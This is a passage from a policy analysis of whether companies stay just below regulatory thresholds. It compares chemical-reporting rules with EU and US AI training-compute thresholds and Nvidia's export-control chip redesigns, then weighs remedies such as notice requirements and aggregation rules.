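|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | $450,000 |
| 2 | 1.31 | $1.8 million |
| 6 | 2.24 | $16 million |
| 12 | 5.00 | $65 million |

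The formula is only a rough guide for cuts as large as those in the last two rows, but the exact numbers don't affect the conclusion that after about six weeks the developer is better off crossing the threshold.

Many developers would never face the choice, because their training compute grows in large steps. A developer that trains one flagship model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, has only about a one-in-eight chance of ever planning a run between 1 and 1.22 times the threshold. It is more likely to go from, say, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year to 3 × 10²⁵ the next.

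Fivefold growth, however, is the pace of the very largest runs. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A developer whose training compute grew no faster than that would spend at least five months in the range. Even a company with a fixed budget can use more compute over time, because chips improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, such a company would pass through the range in about seven months.

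Any cluster below a compute threshold should therefore contain different developers from year to year. A chemical plant, by contrast, could stay at 9,900 pounds for twenty years, giving an inspector time to notice.

Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models above it. A developer just under 10²⁵ FLOP that expected the threshold to rise within a few months would have a better reason to stay below it until then than the table suggests.

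### Estimates around 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI has also listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list runs to about the middle of 2025 and gives numerical estimates for 25 of the models. Two of these are above 10²⁶ FLOP. The other 23 fall into the following ranges, each covering the same proportional increase.

| Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Models |
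|---|---|
| 1.00–1.58 | 6 |
| 1.58–2.51 | 7 |
| 2.51–3.98 | 6 |
| 3.98–6.31 | 3 |
| 6.31–10.0 | 1 |

If developers were avoiding the threshold, the table would show a shortage of models just above it, but if anything it shows a surplus. All six models in the first row have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, a range that would hold about two if the 23 models were spread evenly.

This is only weak evidence that developers ignore the threshold. The EU duties didn't begin until August 2025, and developers had at least started training all of these models by then. They may have known what the law would say, but they had little reason to trim a model that went on the market before the duties began. The list is more useful as a baseline for comparison with later models.

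Epoch's list also begins at the threshold, so it can show missing mass above 10²⁵ but no excess mass below. Researchers face the same limitation with the RMP files. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, but it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. Its estimates for some of these models have margins of error that cross the threshold, and it has too little information to estimate the others.

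Some of the six models near the threshold may belong on the other side of it. The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵, reasoning that it must have taken at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. The figure for Inflection-2 comes from the company's own announcement, but it is probably rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 × 10²⁵. The law applies only above 10²⁵, so the company's figure isn't precise enough to place Inflection-2 on either side.

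Most of the other estimates are much rougher, and Epoch rates only nine of the 25 as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0). Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵. A model in Meta's Llama 3 family used 6.3 × 10²⁴, and the method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵. Both estimates were above the European threshold, although the models' actual compute was below it.

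A developer that trims its run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁴ cuts its compute by about a fifth. An average estimation error could make the trimmed model look like it used 4.3 × 10²⁴ or 2.1 × 10²⁵. Errors this large would hide a cluster just below the threshold and fill any gap just above it with models whose actual compute lies elsewhere.

### Too few models to find a cluster

Better estimates might not be enough, because there are few models. If each tenfold range of compute held 30 models, spread evenly on a log scale, about 2.6 of them (30 × log₁₀(1.22)) would fall between 1 and 1.22 times the threshold. For billion-dollar models, where the cutoff is 1.07, the number would be less than one.

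If every developer in the wider range shrank its run, about five models would sit in an equally wide range just below the threshold, where two or three would be normal. Five or more would appear there by chance about one time in eight, so the excess would not be good evidence of bunching. Reliably detecting a response by every developer would take roughly 100 models per tenfold range, each with an accurate compute figure, and several times as many if only half responded. By comparison, Ozaltun and colleagues had more than 46,000 facilities.

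*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will grow to a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10²⁶. That would leave about 84 between the two thresholds, close to the number needed to detect a full response. However, those models would have accumulated over several years, and the incentives may have changed during that time.

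### Estimates around 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer models

Only two models on Epoch's list have estimates above the American threshold. Grok-3, from xAI, is well above it at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but calls this estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, with the threshold in the middle.

Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are even further apart. Epoch lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 10²⁶ threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, puts two Chinese models at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which it says is 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. That implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, well above the threshold and between five and nine times Epoch's figure. Estimates that differ this much for one of the best-known models near the threshold can't be used to study whether developers avoid crossing it.

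Training compute is easier to estimate for the two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. They use 37 billion and 30 billion parameters for each token, and each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 6*ND* formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their developers could have tripled these runs without reaching the EU threshold, so something else, such as the supply of chips or the cost of running a larger model, must have determined their size.

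Newer models are generally harder to study. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its coverage is limited by what companies and others make public. The usual fallback is the benchmark method, but Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on compute they use after training. Leading developers now build mostly reasoning models, so the fallback is unavailable for most of their new models.

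Outsiders therefore have little evidence for 2026, the first year California's threshold applied. To find avoidance, a researcher would need figures for models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, and state law doesn't require their developers to file any.

Some developers may not know their training compute precisely. Heim and Koessler argue that companies plan large runs carefully and have strong reasons to estimate the compute in advance, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't necessarily disclose or even track the exact amount. Both could be right, since an estimate good enough for ordering chips may still be off by 10 percent. A developer with that much uncertainty would have to aim for 9 × 10²⁴ or lower to be sure of staying under 10²⁵, just as a plant manager who can't predict the year's solvent use has to leave a margin below the reporting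 threshold. That margin would make the developer's model harder to recognize as a case of avoidance.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Every previous GPT model had used more than the one before. A researcher who knew only this and that California was about to adopt a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might suspect OpenAI of shrinking the training run to stay below it.

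Epoch has a commercial explanation. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stage that follows it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more effective by training models to reason. Epoch estimates, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the new techniques could give the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

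OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch says that would have needed more experiments, data and time than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch isn't sure how much that mattered.

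OpenAI wasn't cutting back on compute overall. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This increase doesn't rule out the legal threshold on training as a cause, since a company worried mainly about the threshold might also spend more on experiments for other models, which wouldn't count toward it. But the commercial explanation accounts for the timing and size of the change without assuming that the law had any effect.

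As with the Massachusetts plants that stopped reporting a chemical, the drop alone doesn't show the motive. It would help to know how far below the threshold GPT-5 was, but Epoch's newsletter doesn't give a compute figure for it.

The new techniques could also produce a cluster that has nothing to do with the law. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on Epoch's estimate, so the many leading models trained with less than three times as much would fall below about 6.3 × 10²⁵. A wide enough band under 10²⁶ would contain many models. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again once developers had learned to use the techniques at larger scale, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a reliable compute figure for it would help test this explanation.

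### Chips designed to fall outside an export limit

Evidence from inside a company, such as a planning document that set a run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations because of the law, would be far more convincing than outside estimates. The closest precedent in the AI industry involves the restrictions the United States placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. They covered chips that reached two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800* gives the second limit as 600 gigabytes a second.

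Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded with the A800, a version of its restricted A100 with slower connections. It also made the H800, a cut-down H100 for China. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes a spokesperson saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), Nvidia and other companies reduced the connection speed, without changing peak processing performance, so that the chips fell just outside the rule.

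This is direct evidence of threshold avoidance, because the designs are public and the company explained them. It covers only a handful of products, so it isn't evidence of bunching in the statistical sense. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes clear that the avoidance was legal.

Nvidia gave up the feature that its customers could most easily do without. The US government concluded that the new chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, so the threshold had changed the product but achieved little of its purpose.

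A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed and relied on two other measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

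| Data-center chip | Treatment under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| Performance of 4,800 or more | License |
| Performance of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | License |
| Performance of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice for China |
| Performance of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice for China |

The A800 has the A100's processing power, so its slower connections no longer kept it outside the controls. The density limit addresses the next obvious response, buying many small chips and connecting them. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) notes that the A100 has a density of 6.04, so the government had set its limit of 5.92 just below that of a known product.

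The bureau announced the rule on October 17, 2023, and it was due to take effect a month later. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls already applied to its most powerful data-center chips, including the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Designing around the first rule had given Nvidia an advantage for about a year.

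The episode shows that a leading AI company will redesign a product around a threshold when enough money depends on it. Nvidia stood to lose sales of its best chips to an entire country, whereas a developer that crosses a compute threshold mostly has to do more evaluations, paperwork and security work. In the notch model, *F* was a large share of *V* for Nvidia and is probably a small share for most frontier developers.

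Nvidia could also keep selling the full A100 everywhere else, so only its Chinese customers got the weaker chip. A developer that shrinks a training run gives all its customers a weaker model, unless it pays for a second run. A developer might shrink the run for a small model it would have sold alongside its flagship anyway, but is unlikely to do so for the flagship.

### Whether developers can game a compute threshold

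Heim and Koessler regard training compute as hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable and presumably less dangerous model. Other measures are easier to manipulate. For example, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while barely changing its real abilities. If Heim and Koessler are right, *a* is high, few developers will shrink their runs, and those that do will reduce the risk.

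Their argument is much stronger for large cuts than for small ones. A developer that goes from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to just under 10²⁵ probably ends up with a noticeably weaker model, but one that goes from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ escapes the same duties and loses very little. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which far outweighs a cut of less than a fifth. The developers most likely to bunch are again the ones whose cuts do least for safety, as with cold stores that trim their ammonia to 9,900 pounds.

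Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is far more skeptical. She cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. She argues that the rules left so much about counting FLOP unspecified that developers could easily exploit the gaps. The European Commission has since partly answered this objection by publishing counting methods, but the American state laws still leave some questions open, such as how to treat synthetic data.

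She also doubts that compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Her examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 percent as many parameters. Heim and Koessler reply by distinguishing progress from circumvention. Better methods gradually reduce the compute that everyone needs, but a developer can't come up with a better method just because a law makes it useful to have one.

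Their distinction is the right one for bunching. Aya's success shows what later developers could do with better data and techniques, but not that BLOOM's developers could have trained a much smaller model at the time without losing performance. Hooker is mainly asking a separate question, whether a fixed threshold still catches the right models after a few years, and her examples do matter for that.

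Heim and Koessler's argument for counting only pre-training compute has also weakened. It rested partly on fine-tuning usually taking about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training that began at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Epoch doesn't expect the pace to last much more than a year, but a rule that ignored post-training would already give developers an obvious place to move their compute. The EU and state laws avoid this by counting both stages.

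Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses once customers have it. A developer can let a model generate a longer chain of reasoning, or many attempts at an answer, and get better results without more training. Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as models above it this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a technique of this kind that brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

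Ord thinks, however, that a model like GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute per answer without much more research. The extra cost also recurs with every answer, while a developer pays for training once, so the approach should appeal more to a company with a few demanding customers than to one answering billions of ordinary questions. Developers can also build on existing models, which may let them reach a given level of ability with less training of their own, though the rules on modified models partly cover this.

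Adding use to the count would be difficult because, as Ord points out, the threshold would then depend on how somebody uses the model as well as on the model itself. Two customers could put the same model on opposite sides of it. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) finds that every existing compute threshold attaches its duties to training rather than use. It still describes the thresholds as a useful first screen, which is close to the role Heim and Koessler gave them.

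*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no regime has yet set up an independent technical way to check a developer's reported compute, or to confirm that the developer has disclosed all of its relevant runs. The main evidence is therefore still the developer's own calculation. Heim and Koessler had hoped for more, because they saw it as an advantage of compute that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, could confirm how much a developer had used without seeing its data or designs.

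A developer that replaces training compute with other methods would also show up differently in the data from one that trims a run. If it can get the performance it wants with a tenth of the pre-training, a run planned at 3 × 10²⁶ operations drops to around 3 × 10²⁵, which is too far below the American threshold of 10²⁶ to add to a cluster just under it. A smooth distribution around 10²⁶ would be evidence against small trims, but it couldn't rule out this kind of avoidance. From the outside, such a developer would look very much like OpenAI in 2025.

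## Rules that reduce the gain from staying just below

In the notch model, a manager's reason to stay below a threshold depends on how much the duties increase at the threshold. Regulators can make that increase smaller, or make it harder to get below the threshold on paper. The evidence for most of these remedies is indirect, because researchers can seldom see the bunching that a remedy should reduce.

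### Duties at any quantity

A cold storage warehouse that cuts its ammonia from 11,000 pounds to 9,900 leaves the RMP but remains under the General Duty Clause, section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act. Since November 1990, the clause has required anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards, maintain a safe facility and limit the harm from any release. According to EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020), the clause covers even owners who reduced their inventory to get out of the RMP, because it applies to these substances "in any amount".

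If the duties below the threshold cost a facility *G*, staying below saves only *F* − *G*. In the earlier solvent example, *F* was $5,000 and 89 facilities cut their use to stay below. With a *G* of $2,000, the range above the threshold from which facilities cut back shrinks from 2,236 pounds to 1,732, and the number that do so falls to 69. Bunching is proportional to the square root of the saving, so *G* would have to reach three-quarters of *F* to halve it.

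Owners will count *G* only if they expect EPA to enforce the clause. EPA (2019) alleged that Londonderry Freezer Warehouse in New Hampshire, which had less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, had rusted valves, inadequate alarms and poor ventilation. The company paid $78,200 and spent more than $215,000 on improvements. An owner who puts the chance of such a case at 1 percent a year would expect it to cost about $2,900 a year. A case at one plant can also lead to costs at others. After EPA brought a case over a Pepsi plant in Rhode Island with about 5,800 pounds of ammonia, the companies involved agreed to audit 13 other refrigeration facilities.

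Cases like these take a lot of staff time. EPA (2020) estimates that about 80 percent of the ammonia refrigeration facilities in New England are below 10,000 pounds, and Bowen (2020) writes in *General Duty Clause Pilot* that detailed cases "overwhelm our inspection resources". To save staff time, her EPA office tried sending facilities four questions, including how much ammonia they held and whether they had reviewed its hazards. A facility that hadn't done a review could settle for $5,000 if it completed one with an expert and met with local emergency responders.

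All 67 facilities that received the questions have completed a review, and Bowen credits the pilot for 72 percent of those reviews. The pilot had no comparison group, and EPA planned to inspect only a small subset of the facilities afterwards. The pilot also reintroduced a threshold, since EPA's *Compliance Assurance and Enforcement Focus* (2019) describes the pilot's main targets as facilities with more than 1,000 pounds.

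None of this shows whether the clause reduces bunching at 10,000 pounds. The clause took effect before EPA set the RMP thresholds, so no earlier period had the thresholds without the clause.

The clause is also vague. EPA acknowledges that owners can't check their compliance against a regulation. Ware (2020), in *Enforcement Trends Under The Clean Air Act's General Duty Clause*, adds that the act doesn't define "extremely hazardous substance", so a facility can't consult a complete list to see whether the clause applies.

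### Designation below 10²⁵ FLOP

The nearest counterpart in AI law is the European Commission's power to designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, this risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and may also depend on its autonomy, access to tools and how the provider releases it. Unlike the General Duty Clause, the power adds no duties until the Commission uses it.

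If a developer thinks the Commission will designate its model anyway with probability *p*, shrinking a run to the threshold saves only (1 − *p*)*F* on average. A small *p* barely changes the cutoff for shrinking a run. For the $100 million model with duties that cost $1 million, a *p* of 25 percent lowers the cutoff from 1.22 times the threshold to 1.19, and a *p* of 75 percent lowers it to 1.11.

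The Commission could focus on models just under the threshold, which would raise *p* for the developers most likely to be avoiding it. It could also test capabilities. Cutting compute slightly barely weakens a model, so the reduced and original versions would get similar results. But developers have little experience to help them estimate *p*, since Euronews reported the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules only in October 2026 (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

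### Lower thresholds and smaller steps

A regulator can also split one large jump in duties into several smaller ones. Suppose the $5,000 program in the solvent example is split into four sets of duties that cost $1,250 each and begin at 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 pounds. There are still 40 facilities per 1,000 pounds throughout.

| | One threshold | Four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Range of facilities that cut, at each threshold | 2,236 lb | 1,118 lb |
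| Extra facilities just below each threshold | 89 | 45 |
| Facilities that cut, in total | 89 | 179 |
| Pounds cut, in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of the duties they avoid | $447,000 | $224,000 |

Bunching at each threshold falls by half, and so does the total value of the duties that facilities avoid. But twice as many facilities now adjust their use, each by half as much on average. More managers must watch a threshold, and inspectors have four thresholds to check. If small users outnumber large ones, the lower thresholds will affect even more facilities than the table shows.

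The 2001 lead rule lowered the threshold without reducing the reporting duties. EPA estimated that it would cost about $80 million in the first year, which works out to between $1.16 and $1.45 for each additional pound of releases reported. A short notice that a facility used between 100 and 10,000 pounds of lead would have cost much less, but it would have omitted the release data the rule was meant to collect.

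The Tier II inventories already provide a lighter tier for ammonia, starting at 500 pounds. This tier doesn't work perfectly, since the New England settlements required companies to file any missing Tier II forms.

A lighter duty can still change what plants do. Stavins and Miller report that plants cut their toxic releases by 30 percent more where states made them write pollution prevention plans. This comparison used TRI data, so it may also count as cuts any releases that disappeared from the inventory because a plant fell below a reporting threshold.

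CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* outlines the EU's existing graduated system for AI, which has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that reaches the higher threshold has therefore already done some of the paperwork. But the second step is much larger than the first, because evaluation, incident reporting and security work all start at 10²⁵. Starting one of these duties at 3 × 10²⁴ would make that step smaller, but it would also affect developers that currently have few duties.

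### Asking why a facility left

Massachusetts has an optional question about why a facility stopped reporting a chemical, but it doesn't cover how much the facility still uses. Making the question compulsory and adding a blank for the quantity would fill that gap with little extra work, because a plant already has to calculate its use to know that it needn't report. EPA could add the same blank to its RMP deregistration form. The New England pilot has shown that small ammonia users can answer such a question.

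A rule can also delay the exit of companies that fall below the threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, the Commission can revoke a service's designation only after it has stayed below that number for a whole year, so a company gains nothing from a brief dip.

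If Massachusetts had required one more report from plants that fell below the threshold but still used the chemical, Snyder would have known how far below it each one was. She estimated 2,630 such cases over nine years, so the requirement would have added about 290 reports a year, increasing the number filed by 13 percent. Neither remedy would cover a plant that cut its stock before it ever had to register.

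Training compute has no direct equivalent, because a finished model can't fall back below a threshold. The closest equivalent to an exit is a run that a developer expected to cross the threshold but ended early. EU providers must notify the Commission when they expect to cross. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that they can do so because developers allocate compute to large runs in advance. If a provider gives notice and then stops at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission can ask why it stopped early.

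### Notice of a run near the threshold

A developer leaves no such trace if it decides to stay below the threshold before it has to give notice. A law could therefore require notice of any run planned at more than half the threshold, much as EPA singles out air permits near the major-source threshold. With 30 models in each tenfold range of compute, about nine would fall between half the threshold and the full threshold, so the agency would have few forms to read.

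The notice would show the planned compute and how the developer calculated it, including what it left out and how efficiently it expected its chips to run. The agency could compare this with the final figure and see whether several developers had stopped just below the threshold. But it would not see how much compute each would have used without the law. A company that had already cut its plan from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁴ would truthfully report the smaller number. To detect that, the agency would need earlier budgets or chip orders, which developers would be much less willing to share.

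The notice would create its own threshold, but a minor one. If the form costs $10,000 to prepare and the model is worth $100 million, a developer would shrink its run to avoid the form only if the planned run was no more than about 2 percent above that threshold.

### Proof of staying below

Some rules require a facility to keep evidence that it is below a threshold, such as the tank logs and receipts that go with a permit limit on ammonia. EHS Daily Advisor cautions that not every state will agree to write such a limit.

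The records also have to measure actual emissions. In *Northwest Environmental Defense Center et al v. Casade Kelly Holdings LLC*, environmental groups sued over a plant whose permit allowed it to emit 78 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, below the 100 tons at which stricter rules began. They argued that the calculations behind the permit were unrealistic and that the company had no equipment to measure the plant's actual emissions.

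Accurate measurement matters more as a plant gets closer to the threshold. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP General Duty Clause citations @ cold storage distribution facility* reproduces EPA's allegations against a company whose sign listed 9,995 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system. EPA reasoned that a system so close to the 10,000-pound threshold would probably exceed it at times. A 1 percent error in measuring the charge would be about 100 pounds, twenty times the company's margin. The plant was just below an RMP threshold, but EPA didn't explain in its allegations how the plant arrived at that number. EPA cited the company under the General Duty Clause, which applied on either side of the threshold.

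An AI developer could keep similar evidence by recording chip-hours, token counts and measured chip speeds. Most of these records exist already, so keeping them should cost little. Showing them to an outsider is harder because they reveal how the company trains its models. A law could let an auditor inspect them in confidence, but the American state laws don't require such an inspection of a developer that has concluded it is below 10²⁶ operations.

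### Adding up the parts

Aggregation rules stop a company from splitting one large quantity into several small ones to stay below a threshold. The RMP adds up the quantities in vessels that belong to one process, but not everything a company owns.

In Lakeville, Massachusetts, EPA cited four related cold storage companies under the General Duty Clause, according to AI Analytics. Each had a warehouse with between 5,000 and 9,000 pounds of ammonia, for a total of at least 20,000. A rule that combined the amounts held under related ownership would have put them over the 10,000-pound threshold. That could be reasonable if the aim is to identify companies able to afford a safety program, but it would overstate the worst accident if the warehouses are too far apart for one accident to involve them all. Nothing in the case suggests that the owners had divided the business to avoid a rule.

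The European Commission has proposed an aggregation rule for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as "high-risk", such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat several systems as one if they work together to influence a decision, so that a provider can't avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting them up. The guidelines don't apply to training compute.

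A similar rule for compute would have to define which models to count together. Two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that jointly answer each question might reasonably count as one model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding up everything a developer trains would be too broad, since twenty unrelated models of 6 × 10²³ FLOP reach the same total though none of them is especially capable.

### A second criterion

The effect of a second criterion depends on whether the law joins the two with "or" or "and". Under the EU's rule, either compute or designation can make a model subject to the systemic-risk duties, so a developer has to avoid both. The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers with both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue test protects small companies, but it also lets a developer avoid the duties by staying below either threshold. For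 example, a company with $505 million in revenue and a planned run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could trim the run or delay a few million dollars of sales until January.

A capability criterion applies to a model based on what it can do, regardless of its training compute, but somebody has to judge its capabilities. The Massachusetts spill scores suggest that the judge shouldn't be the developer or a firm the developer pays, since contractors there used the most discretionary part of the worksheet to get sites below the threshold. Independent testing costs more than multiplying parameters by tokens to estimate compute, and it can't be completed before the model is trained.

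### Thresholds that move

Regulators can also revise a threshold when companies have learned to stay below it, or when it no longer covers the right cases. The US government revised its export limit on chips after Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay below the first one. Orrick expects the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models to keep changing as the technology advances.

A planned cut in the threshold, like those in the early TRI schedule, makes it less worthwhile to stop just below the current level, while a planned increase gives developers just below it a reason to wait. But frequent changes break up the data researchers use to follow trends, and a company may not know what the rules will be when it commits money to a plant or a training run.

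### The case for a simple threshold

A simple threshold lets most small firms easily find out that they don't have to do anything. In New England, about four ammonia refrigeration facilities are below the RMP threshold for every one above it. Applying the full program to all of them would require about five times as many safety plans.

Even a light duty can be expensive in total. In the solvent example, 400 facilities would use less than 10,000 pounds if there were no threshold. Requiring a $500 form from each would cost $200,000 a year, mainly to find the 89 facilities that had cut their use to stay below. That is about $2,250 for each of the 89, compared with the $5,000 in duties each one avoids. If only ten facilities had cut their use, the forms would cost several times as much as the avoided duties.

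Dudley argues more broadly against lower TRI thresholds, writing that information costs money to produce and that more of it can confuse people instead of helping them. Pounds of a chemical don't measure the danger to a family, and she points out that a plate of fresh fruit contains several substances with alarming names. Her objection is weaker where the missing information would change a conclusion, as it did for trends in Massachusetts. Stavins and Miller warned that raising the TRI thresholds could lose a substantial amount of information.

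Knowing in advance which duties apply is worth more to AI developers than to most chemical users, because AI developers spend so much before they have a product. A start-up that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can confirm with one multiplication that it is well below the EU's compute threshold. Under a capability test alone, it would have to train the model before it knew its duties. There may also be little avoidance to prevent, since only two or three models are likely to fall just above the threshold. Both points favor requiring an inexpensive notice for runs near the threshold over imposing a broad new duty on every small developer.
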